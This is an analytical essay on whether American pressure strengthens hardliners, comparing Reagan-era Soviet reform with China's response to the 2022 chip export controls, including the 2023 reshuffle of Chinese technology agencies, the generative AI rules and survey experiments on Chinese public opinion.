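The Soviet Union in the 1980s is the best-documented case of American pressure on a divided Communist leadership. President Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 and began the largest peacetime military build-up in American history. Four years later, the Soviet Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev as general secretary, and he reformed the system at home and sought agreements with the West. Many participants later wrote memoirs or gave interviews. Even so, scholars disagree over whether Reagan's pressure helped the Soviet reformers, held them back or hardly affected them. *Soviet reform and the end of the Cold War* (1991) reported "little consensus" on where the changes had come from, and scholars were still arguing about it at the end of the 1990s.

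### Snyder's case for Western influence

Snyder (1989), in *International Leverage on Soviet Domestic Change*, argued that the West could help Gorbachev succeed and would be safer if he did. Western commentators in the late 1980s commonly agreed that his success would make the West safer, but thought the West could do nothing to bring it about. Snyder drew on evidence from the domestic politics of great powers over the previous century, the history of the Soviet Union, and the political forces around Gorbachev.

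Snyder pointed to Gourevitch's case of Germany after 1873, where landowners and heavy industry allied in support of tariffs and empire and ended the comparatively liberal phase of Bismarck's rule. Japan in the early 1920s is an example of the opposite effect. An observer at the time connected Japan's peaceful foreign policy and growing democracy with free trade and the Washington treaty, which limited the great powers' navies.

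Snyder's report *The Gorbachev Revolution* (1988) traced the Soviet Union's militant institutions to Stalin's drive to industrialise in the face of foreign threats. Stalin warned that Russia was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or be crushed. His government used memories of a war scare in 1927 to turn workers' grievances against enemies abroad and their supposed agents at home. Ambitious young activists then exaggerated the danger of foreign subversion to remove the older officials who blocked their promotion. The Party apparatus and the arms industry kept citing the threat to protect their budgets and powers long after they had finished the work Stalin created them for.

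This history is weaker evidence for the effect of foreign pressure than it first appears, because Stalin and his allies created much of the atmosphere themselves. Snyder also noted that Soviet domestic controls loosened during the Second World War, even though the foreign threat was most intense then.

Snyder saw a contest in Gorbachev's Russia between the intelligentsia (scientists, writers and other educated professionals) and an older coalition of Party militants and the arms industry. Gorbachev relied on the intelligentsia and wanted more foreign trade and lower military spending, both of which required calm relations with the West. Yegor Ligachev, the second-ranking member of the Politburo, favoured more cautious reform, and his view of détente was closer to that of Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982. If Gorbachev's programme ran into trouble, Ligachev could replace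 it with a smaller one.

Snyder therefore advised Washington to avoid intense challenges that would push the reforms in a military direction, and to answer real Soviet concessions with its own, so that Gorbachev's opponents could not call conciliation a failure. But he also wanted the West to bargain hard. For example, it should admit the Soviet Union to the main trade and monetary organizations only if Moscow changed how it set prices. He was forecasting while the reforms were still under way, and he called his conclusions working hypotheses.

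### Did Reagan's pressure help the reformers?

Supporters of Reagan's policy argue instead that US pressure forced Soviet leaders to seek accommodation abroad and reform at home. *Reagan, Gorbachev and the emergence of ‘New Political Thinking’* (Patman, 1999) sets out this argument and its rivals. Between 1981 and 1984, Reagan raised military spending to 7% of national output, backed anti-communist guerrillas on three continents and called the Soviet Union an evil empire. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. By official figures, average annual Soviet growth had already fallen from 7.8% in the late 1960s to 2.5% in the early 1980s. On this view, the Soviet Union could not afford another arms race with a richer and more advanced rival.

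One objection is that the build-up came before the reforms but did not necessarily cause them. Most of the Soviet military burden also dated from before Reagan's presidency. The historians Archie Brown and Raymond Garthoff mainly credit a change of generations, since Gorbachev had made his career after Stalin's death and took a new view of foreign policy. Michael MccGwire, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that Reagan delayed the shift in Soviet policy. According to MccGwire, American pressure made Moscow less willing to compromise, and Soviet policy turned conciliatory only in 1987, mainly because of failings in the Soviet system.

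Patman himself thinks that American pressure and economic decline together gave existing reformers an opening. He dates the rethinking to the months after Brezhnev's death in November 1982, more than two years before Gorbachev took power. Hardliners held that the people who dominated Washington would always be hostile, so arms talks could only leave the Soviet Union worse off. Their opponents, whom Patman calls "system modernisers", replied that Soviet assertiveness in the late 1970s had helped bring Reagan to power. They also believed that a softer line would strengthen moderates in Washington such as Secretary of State George Shultz.

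Glaser doubted that moderates could keep up this argument for long without some sign of restraint from the other side. Moderates in Moscow kept it up through most of Reagan's first term, but they had some US engagement to point to. Reagan met the Soviet ambassador secretly in February 1983, and in July he answered a private letter about arms from Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor. The two governments signed a long-term grain agreement the same month. Patman therefore describes pressure combined with negotiation, which is poor evidence for what pressure achieves when a government refuses to talk.

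Military spending and appointments moved in different directions during these years. MccGwire found that Soviet planners reversed earlier cuts in weapons production and that the 1986 to 1990 plan included a rise of around 40% in military spending. Alexander Yakovlev, later one of Gorbachev's closest allies, recalled that harsh Western statements hurt the Soviet economy because the military was given more money in response.

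The appointments did not move steadily in one direction either. Tension peaked in November 1983, when Soviet leaders reportedly suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for a nuclear attack. Andropov, who died three months later, had wanted Gorbachev to succeed him, but the leadership chose the elderly Konstantin Chernenko. In September 1984 it removed Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff and a prominent hardliner, and in March 1985 Gorbachev won the leadership by a slim majority. An outsider who had followed only the military budget would have missed the reformers' rise.

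Patman cites testimony from Soviet officials in support. Nikolai Leonov, a general in the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that SDI "played a powerful psychological role" and showed how far Soviet technology had fallen behind. Sergei Chugrov, a Moscow journal editor, told Patman in 1995 that the old system could probably have struggled on for ten years or so without an adversary like Reagan. This testimony is strong evidence that Reagan alarmed the leadership, but weaker evidence that he led it to choose Gorbachev, because the witnesses spoke a decade later, when, as one former Party official put it, "many claim to be the parent of these changes".

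Snyder, however, cites the judgement of Harry Gelman, a specialist on Soviet politics, that the military and the ideologues were still suppressing the reformers' conclusions under Andropov. Both accounts may be right, since Patman's signs of new thinking from 1983 and 1984 are largely articles, speeches and private proposals. The reformers had begun to argue their case in public but did not yet control policy.

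According to Patman, the modernisers included people in the KGB and the armed forces as well as the Party. In the 1970s, many of them gathered around Andropov, then head of the KGB. The KGB was therefore not a single hardline bloc, and the MSS and the CAC may not be either.

Patman and Snyder seem to disagree about what American pressure does because they studied different moments. In the early 1980s, pressure fell on a leadership that had followed Brezhnev's assertive policy, and it helped to discredit that policy. By 1988, Gorbachev had adopted a conciliatory policy, and renewed pressure would have made it look naive. Pressure weakened the people responsible for current policy in the first case and would have done the same in the second.

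### Why Beijing may respond differently

On this reading, how US hostility affects China depends partly on whether Chinese officials can blame it on their own government's policy. The Soviet modernisers could blame Soviet policy because Brezhnev was dead. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985, and each death gave the Politburo a chance to choose a different course. Xi has led the Party since 2012, so Chinese officials have no recent predecessor to blame.

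The weak Soviet economy also gave reformers an argument that their Chinese counterparts lack. The Soviet military had absorbed 15% to 20% of national output throughout the 1970s, harvests failed repeatedly, and falling oil prices cut the foreign currency that paid for imports. SDI then threatened to start a new competition in the technologies where Moscow was weakest. China's growth has slowed, but it has a large and competitive technology industry, and its leaders have much less reason to conclude that their whole system has failed.

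Countries also respond differently to technological shocks. The Soviet modernisers took their country's backwardness as proof that it needed economic reform and better relations with the West. Beijing already had a detailed programme of self-reliance before the broad chip controls of 2022, and the controls made it look prudent. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to lead China to increase subsidies than to rethink its foreign policy as a whole, unless the subsidies fail.

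Finally, Snyder describes states where a single ruler or a united leadership restrains coalitions of aggressive interest groups, as he thought had happened in the Soviet Union. If Xi has the same control over his agencies, American hostility would affect policy mainly through his own beliefs, the first of Glaser's two routes.

### Experiments on Chinese public opinion

American hostility might also help hardliners by making the Chinese public angry. Chinese leaders cite public opinion when they respond to Washington. According to *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), the government asked for public comments in 2018 on how to answer Trump's tariff threats, and later defended its retaliation partly by saying the public supported it. But a government that has already decided to retaliate has an obvious reason to cite popular support.

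Survey experiments can show whether hostile acts change opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their average answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably an effect of the text.

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe report two experiments on how Chinese citizens judge their government's words during territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, and the other reminded people of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out. Li and Chen (2018) found similar disapproval of empty threats in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, who worried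 about damage to the country's reputation. So Chinese leaders can please the public with angry language about American policy, provided they avoid specific promises.

*Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined two survey experiments with a study of real US naval patrols in the South China Sea, whose timing the researchers did not control. It found that when people saw an incident as a provocation, they put more pressure on the government to respond and disapproved more if it did not. This contradicts the common assumption that people rally behind their leaders when a foreign country threatens them. Leaders faced the same reaction without a new incident when they invoked a remembered or exaggerated provocation.

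This is the closest experimental support for the hardening claim, because it links an American act to greater political damage at home for Chinese leaders who show restraint. But people can easily picture and resent a naval patrol near islands that China claims. An export rule on chip-making equipment is technical, and most people learn about it from media that the Party controls, so the leadership has some influence over whether they see it as a provocation. In *Can China Back Down?*, an experiment on an imagined conflict with Japan, the responses suggested that leaders could also reduce public demands for toughness by threatening economic sanctions, appealing to China's peaceful identity or accepting United Nations mediation.

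Older grievances affect how people interpret new disputes. SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, describes an experiment with 1,890 Chinese internet users in which reminders of China's "Century of Humiliation" by foreign powers made people more suspicious of foreign governments in international disputes. State media have promoted this story since the early 1990s, long before the chip controls. American hostility may confirm the story for many people, but it did not create their suspicion.

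### A null result on American politics

Not every reminder of American behaviour changes Chinese opinion. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (2024), by Rachel Myrick and Chen Wang, examines a common fear in Washington that America's partisan divisions make its rivals bolder. Myrick and Wang surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022. Half read four screens of text and pictures about the split between Democrats and Republicans, with wording adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The other half read nothing. Both groups then rated how assertive China should be towards the United States, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

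The two averages were almost identical (t = 0.13, p = 0.9), with a gap about an eighth of the size that chance alone would typically produce. The sample was probably large enough to detect anything but a very small average shift. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.044 points, and the 95% range for the true effect would run from roughly −0.08 to +0.09 points.

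The text also did not make readers more likely to expect the United States to become weaker (p = 0.23), less active abroad (p = 0.87) or more assertive towards China (p = 0.67). They had understood the text, since they were less likely than people who had not read it to say afterwards that the two American parties often agree.

Myrick and Wang also studied how eight rival governments, including China's, behaved after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Their hostility towards the United States rose slightly, mostly in mocking or critical statements, and the increase disappeared within two weeks.

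These results are weak evidence about the effect of chip controls, because the text described American division, not hostility. They are more relevant to hostile statements by individual American politicians, because they suggest that ordinary Chinese citizens see US domestic politics as largely separate from US policy towards China. If officials do the same, a harsh speech in Congress should affect them less than a new rule from the Commerce Department.

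### From public anger to AI policy

All these surveys share some weaknesses. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) describes two long-standing ones: it is hard to find representative samples and hard to get people to say what they really think. Myrick and Wang's online sample matched the census on age and sex, but people who answer such surveys tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. The state also shapes public opinion. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a conference paper from April 2026 that re-analyses earlier experiments, concludes that propaganda shifts views on policy across a wide range of audiences. Public anger at Washington may therefore be partly the result of a decision Beijing has already made.

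Even genuine public anger would change who controls AI policy only if the leadership felt pressured by it, decided to respond through AI policy, and then gave a security agency more power. None of the experiments measured any of these steps. The public also has little reason to care about some of the outcomes that matter most for risk cooperation. Angry citizens may want sanctions on an American company, but few would notice if a safety researcher needed a new permit to attend a conference abroad.

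If public opinion were driving Chinese policy, Beijing would respond to American measures mostly in visible ways, such as retaliation by the Ministry of Commerce, strong words from the foreign ministry, or perhaps a cancelled summit. Quiet restrictions on scientists point to a different cause, such as fear of espionage or an agency's own ambitions. Public anger could still hurt scientific contacts if a dialogue with the United States became public soon after a new American sanction, when a meeting might look like weakness.

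The attitudes of officials and experts would be more informative, but few surveys reach them. Weiss analysed five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites and found their views on foreign policy more hawkish than dovish. For AI diplomacy, general hawkishness may matter less than whether people expect cooperation to work. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, measured pessimism about cooperation directly and found it related to, but distinct from, dislike of the United States. An official can dislike the United States and still want talks on AI accidents.

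## The October 2022 chip controls and the reshuffle of 2023

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from many of the tools for making them. It was the broadest American measure yet against Chinese AI. Five months later, Beijing reorganised its technology bureaucracy. If the hardening claim is right, both the security agencies and the advocates of self-reliance should have gained from that reshuffle. The advocates of self-reliance did gain, but the main winner on AI was the NDRC, the economic planning agency, partly at the expense of the CAC, the internet regulator.

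### What the controls restricted

Sellers now needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They also needed one for anything that would go into a Chinese supercomputer.

The department also set out to stop China from making such chips itself. It required licences to supply Chinese factories that made advanced memory chips, or processors of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer technology). It would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories produce chips. This hurt Chinese chipmakers because they had recruited many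 of their senior managers and engineers abroad, according to Tiffert's history of Chinese chip policy, *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*.

Unlike the chip restrictions themselves, one part of the package gave Beijing a way to win relief. American officials inspect foreign companies to see where exported goods end up, which requires the host government's cooperation. If the host government held up an inspection for 60 days, the Commerce Department would put the company on a warning list. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. The department added 31 organisations to the warning list that day but removed nine that had met its requirements. An official in Beijing who favoured compromise could have cited those nine removals to argue for cooperation.

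American officials justified the controls mainly on military grounds, citing weapons design, battlefield planning and autonomous systems, but they also mentioned surveillance and China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a client note from the law firm Covington, called the rules a new approach to "technology containment". It traced them to a speech on 16 September in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, rather than staying only a couple of generations ahead. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to hold China back in general.

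### How Beijing read them

Beijing's first public responses were diplomatic and legal. The day after Washington announced the controls, the foreign ministry accused it of abusing export controls to preserve US technological dominance, and in December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

Officials had reason to be more alarmed than this response suggests. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy since 2017, the controls looked like a major and possibly existential threat to Chinese AI in late 2022. Their effect later proved modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chip designer Nvidia made new ones that stayed just within the limits. But officials made the decisions of early 2023 before this was clear, when they still feared that the controls could cripple Chinese AI.

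Asia Society's *Beijing’s Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* describes how official language changed. In 2019, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, gave MOST fairly bland priorities, such as better long-term planning and more basic research. In December 2022, he wrote of "resolutely winning the battle for critical technologies". The following March, Xi told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were practising "comprehensive containment, encirclement, and suppression against China". A couple of years earlier, Beijing had rejected even the phrase "strategic competition" as a description of US-China relations.

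These statements show that Chinese leaders now openly cited American pressure as a reason for their technology policy. They are weaker evidence about the October controls. Xi spoke five months later, and relations had also worsened for other reasons, including China's refusal to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### The March 2023 reorganisation

In the same month as Xi's remark, Beijing announced a plan to reorganise the Party and the government. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, created the Central Science and Technology Commission. This Party body deliberates on national science strategy, chooses major research projects, plans the network of national laboratories and coordinates military with civilian research. It replaced four older leading groups, and MOST became its office.

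A senior cabinet member tied the change at MOST directly to foreign pressure when he presented the government's part of the plan to the legislature (Xiao 2023, *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*). He said that China faced a grim situation, with international competition in technology and "external containment and suppression", so it had to organise its scientists better to master key technologies. This is the clearest official statement that outside pressure changed a Chinese institution relevant to AI.

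But Xiao mentioned foreign suppression under only one of the thirteen headings in his speech. The same plan created a Party commission for finance, also to strengthen the Party's "centralized and unified leadership", and chip controls cannot explain that. Xi was moving power from the State Council to the Party in several fields at once, so he might have created a science commission even without the chip controls.

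Xi also had a domestic reason to want tighter control of technology spending. Tiffert describes an $18.5 billion chip factory project in Wuhan that failed in 2020 without one finished building. One of its founders had little more than an elementary school education and was using a false identity. In the summer of 2022, the authorities arrested or investigated the former head of the industry ministry (MIIT) and several people who had run the state chip fund. Xi then put MIIT under Jin Zhuanglong, who had helped run the Party office for merging military and civilian technology. Xi chose Jin in July 2022, three months before Washington announced the chip controls, so the appointment is not evidence that the controls gave security officials more influence.

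MOST moved closer to the Party leadership but lost much of its daily work. MIIT took over planning for high-tech industry and oversight of science parks, the labour ministry took over recruiting foreign experts, and MOST stopped reviewing individual research projects. CSET described the result as a weakened ministry, while Asia Society called it leaner but more powerful. In July 2023, a Carnegie Endowment paper predicted that MOST's profile in AI regulation would rise, but Sheehan finds that it has been less involved in domestic AI rules since the reform. The clearest beneficiary was the Party centre, as one would expect if foreign threats mainly strengthen whoever already holds central power.

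The reorganisation also affected the people most likely to favour limits on risky research. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission had been a decision-making body of the State Council, but the plan made it an expert committee under the new Party commission. Its members lost their formal role in decisions, though they may have gained more direct access to the leaders who now make them.

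The same reform set up the National Data Administration under the NDRC. It took over the CAC office's work on the "Digital China" plan, smart cities and information sharing between departments, while the CAC kept data security. Xiao justified the new agency by citing data's importance to the economy and national competitiveness, without mentioning containment.

### The NDRC's two sources of influence

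Outsiders know little about how the NDRC coordinates AI policy. Sheehan has heard that one of the agency's deputy heads leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NDRC also tried to establish a procedure under which officials assess how new regulations would affect the economy, and especially business confidence, before issuing them. Such a procedure would give the NDRC grounds to object to rules written by censors.

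Sheehan attributes the coordinating job to the shock of ChatGPT, but the chip controls probably helped the NDRC too. In 2021, it launched a project to link computing centres across the country and move more data processing to western China, where land and electricity are cheap. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a report from the German research institute MERICS, describes how the shortage of advanced chips gave this project a new purpose. One part of the network, built by a state laboratory in Shenzhen with Huawei, combines different kinds of chips and allocates their computing power like a public utility. This makes better use of weaker Chinese processors and stockpiled American ones. By March 2023, more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning centres for AI computing.

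The NDRC already had the project before the controls made it more valuable. But the NDRC, which gained from this, is a planning agency whose main interest is growth.

### Two meetings in May

Official reports of two meetings Xi chaired in May 2023 treat AI very differently. On 5 May, the Party's economic commission called for seizing the opportunities of a new technological revolution, with AI as its example, according to Diacron's *CCFEA First Meeting Stresses Accelerating Industrial System Modernization and Improving Industrial Policies* (2023). On 30 May, the National Security Commission called for better security governance of "network data and artificial intelligence" and told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023).

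The security meeting is the best evidence from 2023 that AI was becoming a matter for the security agencies, but that evidence is weaker than the dramatic language suggests. AI appears in half a clause, beside network data. The two documents that Xinhua names as adopted concerned early warning of national security risks in general and public education about security. Xinhua names no agency with a new task in AI and does not specify which dangers the commission had in mind. *Anquan*, which can mean "security" or "safety", could refer here to censorship, data leaks or dangerous models.

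Premier Li Qiang and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, attended both meetings, so the meetings were not the work of rival camps either. The same leaders wanted both more AI and tighter security, and left the agencies to work out how to combine them.

### The generative AI rules

That combination was already taking shape in the rules for chatbots, which are this period's strongest counter-example to the hardening claim. Baidu, the search company, had opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023. On 11 April, the CAC published draft rules for all such services. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the full text as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The draft made companies responsible for everything their models produced, as if they had written it themselves.

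Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The Carnegie Endowment calls the scale of these objections unprecedented. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, criticized the draft in security terms, arguing in the title of an essay that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, lists SenseTime, Xiaomi, Megvii and research institutes attached to MIIT among those who gave their views. It also compares the draft with the final version, which the CAC and six other agencies issued on 10 July.

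| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Joint rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and public services | Services offered to the public in China |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
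| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines in the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Chips | Not mentioned | Encouragement for Chinese innovation in chips and for "safe and reliable" chips |

Of these provisions, the research exemption mattered most to laboratories, because it let them build and test models without involving the CAC until they wanted to release one. The fines were the least important, since even the largest would have been about $15,000, a negligible sum for Baidu.

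The addition of chips shows that the American controls did affect the text. The April draft already favoured Chinese algorithms and "secure and reliable" computing, but someone added chips to both lists before July. The final rules also encourage companies to share computing power, a clause that The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* connects with the US controls on advanced processors. American pressure thus added some support for self-reliance to the one major AI regulation of 2023, while the censor's demands became weaker.

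It is harder to say how much influence the CAC lost. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules, though it had not signed the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes. The police ministry signed all three. The NDRC's decision to sign is more significant than its second place among the signatories, which the Carnegie Endowment interprets as a gain in influence. The six agencies after the CAC appear in the State Council's standard order for ministries, so the NDRC's place is little evidence of its influence.

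The CAC also routinely softens its drafts and brings in other agencies to issue the final rules with it. An earlier Carnegie Endowment study found that a draft usually circulates among the CAC's own bureaus and then other ministries before the public sees it. A revised version then returns to the ministries. The CAC often publishes the draft alone and the final text with other agencies, which may bring their own demands. When the competition regulator joined the rules on recommendation algorithms, the text gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Part of what looks like a defeat for the CAC in 2023 was normal procedure, though the changes were unusually favourable to industry.

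The CAC ended 2023 with weaker rules than it had wanted, but after July it recovered some ground through enforcement. Companies had to register their models, and although this was formally a simple filing, officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's answers. Registration therefore worked much like a licence, and the CAC still decided which chatbots the public could use. By early September, eleven companies had approval to offer their services, and the total for the year was 64. In October 2023, a standards body published draft tests that set numerical thresholds for this review. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of a model's answers to politically sensitive questions had to be acceptable.

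The conflict with Washington did give the CAC one new use. On 21 May 2023, it announced that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a cybersecurity review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. Many observers took this as retaliation for the chip controls. Two days later, the CAC internally approved the softer AI rules. It had become harsher towards an American company and more lenient towards Chinese ones at almost the same time. The hardening claim doesn't account for this combination, because it covers only whether agencies gain or lose influence.

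### Carnegie's four eras

A Carnegie Endowment paper offers a general explanation for the CAC's changing fortunes. It argues that Chinese leaders loosen control to let companies catch up when they think their country is behind in technology, and tighten it when they feel strong. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four eras on this basis.

| Era | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economic growth or investment | Leading agency | Policy |
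|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | MOST | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | CAC | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, penalties for technology companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | CAC and NDRC | Softer rules for generative AI, plans for a general AI law delayed |
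| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Strong again, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model | Venture funding for AI start-ups down almost 50% in early 2025 | Undecided | Labels for AI-generated content, a push to use AI across the economy |

This account predicts the opposite of the hardening claim for the CAC. Under it, an export control that sets Chinese AI back makes leaders feel weak, and they respond by restraining the CAC. The CAC would gain power if the controls failed or Chinese companies got around them. Both accounts predict a push for self-reliance, since a country that feels behind and cut off will spend more on replacing foreign chips.

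Carnegie's account and the hardening claim also differ over which American measures matter. A hostile speech does not leave Chinese companies short of anything, so under Carnegie's account it should have no loosening effect, but under the hardening claim it should help the security agencies on its own.

The events of 2023 fit Carnegie's account better. The earlier Carnegie Endowment study attributes the CAC's rise from 2020 onward to domestic events. This suggests that the rise was not a delayed response to the American trade war of 2018 and 2019, as a defender of the hardening claim could argue if hostility works slowly. In August 2019, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days and set off a public argument about privacy and faked video. The CAC issued its first rules on deepfakes that November. By December 2020, it had got both deepfakes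 and recommendation algorithms onto the Party leadership's list of subjects for new law.

Carnegie's account also has weaknesses. It rests on three turning points, and some of its evidence for the leaders' confidence comes from the policies that confidence is supposed to explain. The paper also claims that technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, but its own figures show steady growth in the first era, when leaders still thought China was behind. If that era is typical, the technology gap matters more than the economy. Officials may have written few AI rules before 2020 simply because the technology was new.

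### ChatGPT and the slump

Beijing moved from crackdown to catch-up while facing three problems at once. The US had imposed the chip controls, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 had shown that Chinese laboratories were well behind, and the economy was in its worst condition for decades. Growth in 2022 was the second-lowest in at least forty years, property investment fell by 10%, and some local governments could not pay salaries. In November and December, people protested against the Covid lockdowns. By June 2023, youth unemployment had reached 21.3%, and the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

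Either of the other shocks, ChatGPT or the economic slump, could have produced much of what happened to AI policy in 2023 without the controls. Regulators decided to write rules for generative AI because of ChatGPT. Companies that needed to catch up with OpenAI would have had reason to object to an impossible standard of accuracy even if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. A government short of growth and jobs had reason to listen to them. The slump also helps explain why leaders turned to the NDRC in particular, since economic recovery is its job.

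The deepfake regulation was Beijing's first chance after the chip controls to go easier on its AI companies, and it did not. The CAC and two ministries signed the regulation seven weeks after the controls and five days before ChatGPT appeared. It was fully part of the crackdown, requiring real-name registration and labels. This is only weak evidence that the controls alone were not enough to change Beijing's approach, because the CAC had published the draft in January and had probably settled most of the text before October.

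MERICS gives American pressure a larger role. It suggests that the CAC, China's internet censor, relaxed its rules in 2023 to support Chinese developers "amid intense geopolitical competition". If so, the pressure worked against the CAC. The word "competition" also covers both ChatGPT, a commercial product, and the export controls, an act of government.

Of the 2023 changes, the science commission is the one that the controls most plausibly caused. Xiao named foreign suppression as the reason for it, and neither a chatbot nor a property crisis created a need for a new body to plan research. But on 6 September 2022, a month before the controls, Xi had already chaired a meeting on what he calls the "new type whole-nation system", in which the state directs laboratories and companies towards technologies that China lacks. The commission looks like the next step in that programme. American officials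 had restricted some individual companies before that meeting, so US pressure may still have helped prompt the programme, but the October rules did not.

Advocates of cooperation on AI risk did not lose influence in the year after the controls. The Carnegie Endowment finds that more senior Chinese academics began to speak about catastrophic dangers such as loss of human control. In November 2023, China sent a delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit. Alarm over ChatGPT may have helped these advocates by making leaders want to understand the most powerful models.

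### Did self-reliance come first?

The remaining part of the hardening claim, that US hostility strengthened the advocates of self-reliance, depends on how strong they already were. China put semiconductors into its state plans in 1956. The current campaign dates from 2014, when the State Council published a guideline for the chip industry and created a national investment fund. A year later, Made in China 2025 set targets for China to meet 40% of its own demand for chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

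State support for chipmakers was already very large by then. Tiffert cites calculations by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that subsidies equalled 40% of revenue at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, between 2014 and 2018, compared with about 3% at three leading foreign companies. Even so, factories in China met only 15.9% of the country's chip demand in 2020, and Chinese-owned companies met only 5.9%.

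The first severe American shock came in April 2018, when Washington banned sales of American components to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, for breaking a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and survived only because President Trump agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. After that, nobody in Beijing could dismiss the danger of a sudden cut-off as theoretical. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which cut it off from many American suppliers.

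Spending grew after these events, but it had been growing before.

| Date | Programme | Size | American measures shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip fund | About $20 billion | None on this scale |
| 2019 | Second national chip fund | About $32 billion | The ZTE ban and the Huawei listing |
| 2021 | Shanghai's financing for a local chip cluster | $50 billion | Tighter rules on chips for Huawei in 2020 |
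| 2024 | Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion | The October 2022 controls and their extension in 2023 |

Each national fund was roughly 50% larger than the one before it, or slightly more. The 2022 controls did not obviously change that trend. US action against ZTE and Huawei may have contributed to the creation of the second fund, but a successor was likely anyway because the first had been investing for five years.

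Analysts in Washington still disagree about what the controls did. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that supports a hard line on China, argues that Beijing's drive to make its own chips is long-standing doctrine and "not a response to U.S. policy". It cites the 2014 fund and the five-year plans, and argues that the controls make those plans much harder to carry out. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* agrees that the drive is old but argues that the controls greatly accelerated it. It estimates public funding at $150 billion since 2014–15.

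FDD and CSIS disagree less than it seems. FDD disputes the claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, but CSIS does not make that claim. Both can also be right about the effects, if the controls made China try harder while making success more difficult. They do disagree about whether Chinese customers would have kept buying foreign technology if Washington had let them.

Tiffert explains that before 2022, Chinese chipmakers were reluctant to settle for domestic equipment while better foreign machines were on sale, and investors saw little profit in developing substitutes. For decades the government pressed companies to buy Chinese, with disappointing results. According to CSIS, Chinese suppliers had only 10 to 15% of the domestic market for chip-making equipment before the controls. Their share then rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of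 30%. Chinese chips met about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, far below the 70% in the plan.

The timing supports CSIS's account, and so does the mechanism, since a company that fears losing its foreign supplier has a reason to find a Chinese one. But the figures cannot separate the effect of that fear from the effects of subsidies, better Chinese machines and orders from the government, which also increased. The 30% target for equipment predates the controls, which suggests that planners had expected much of the rise without them.

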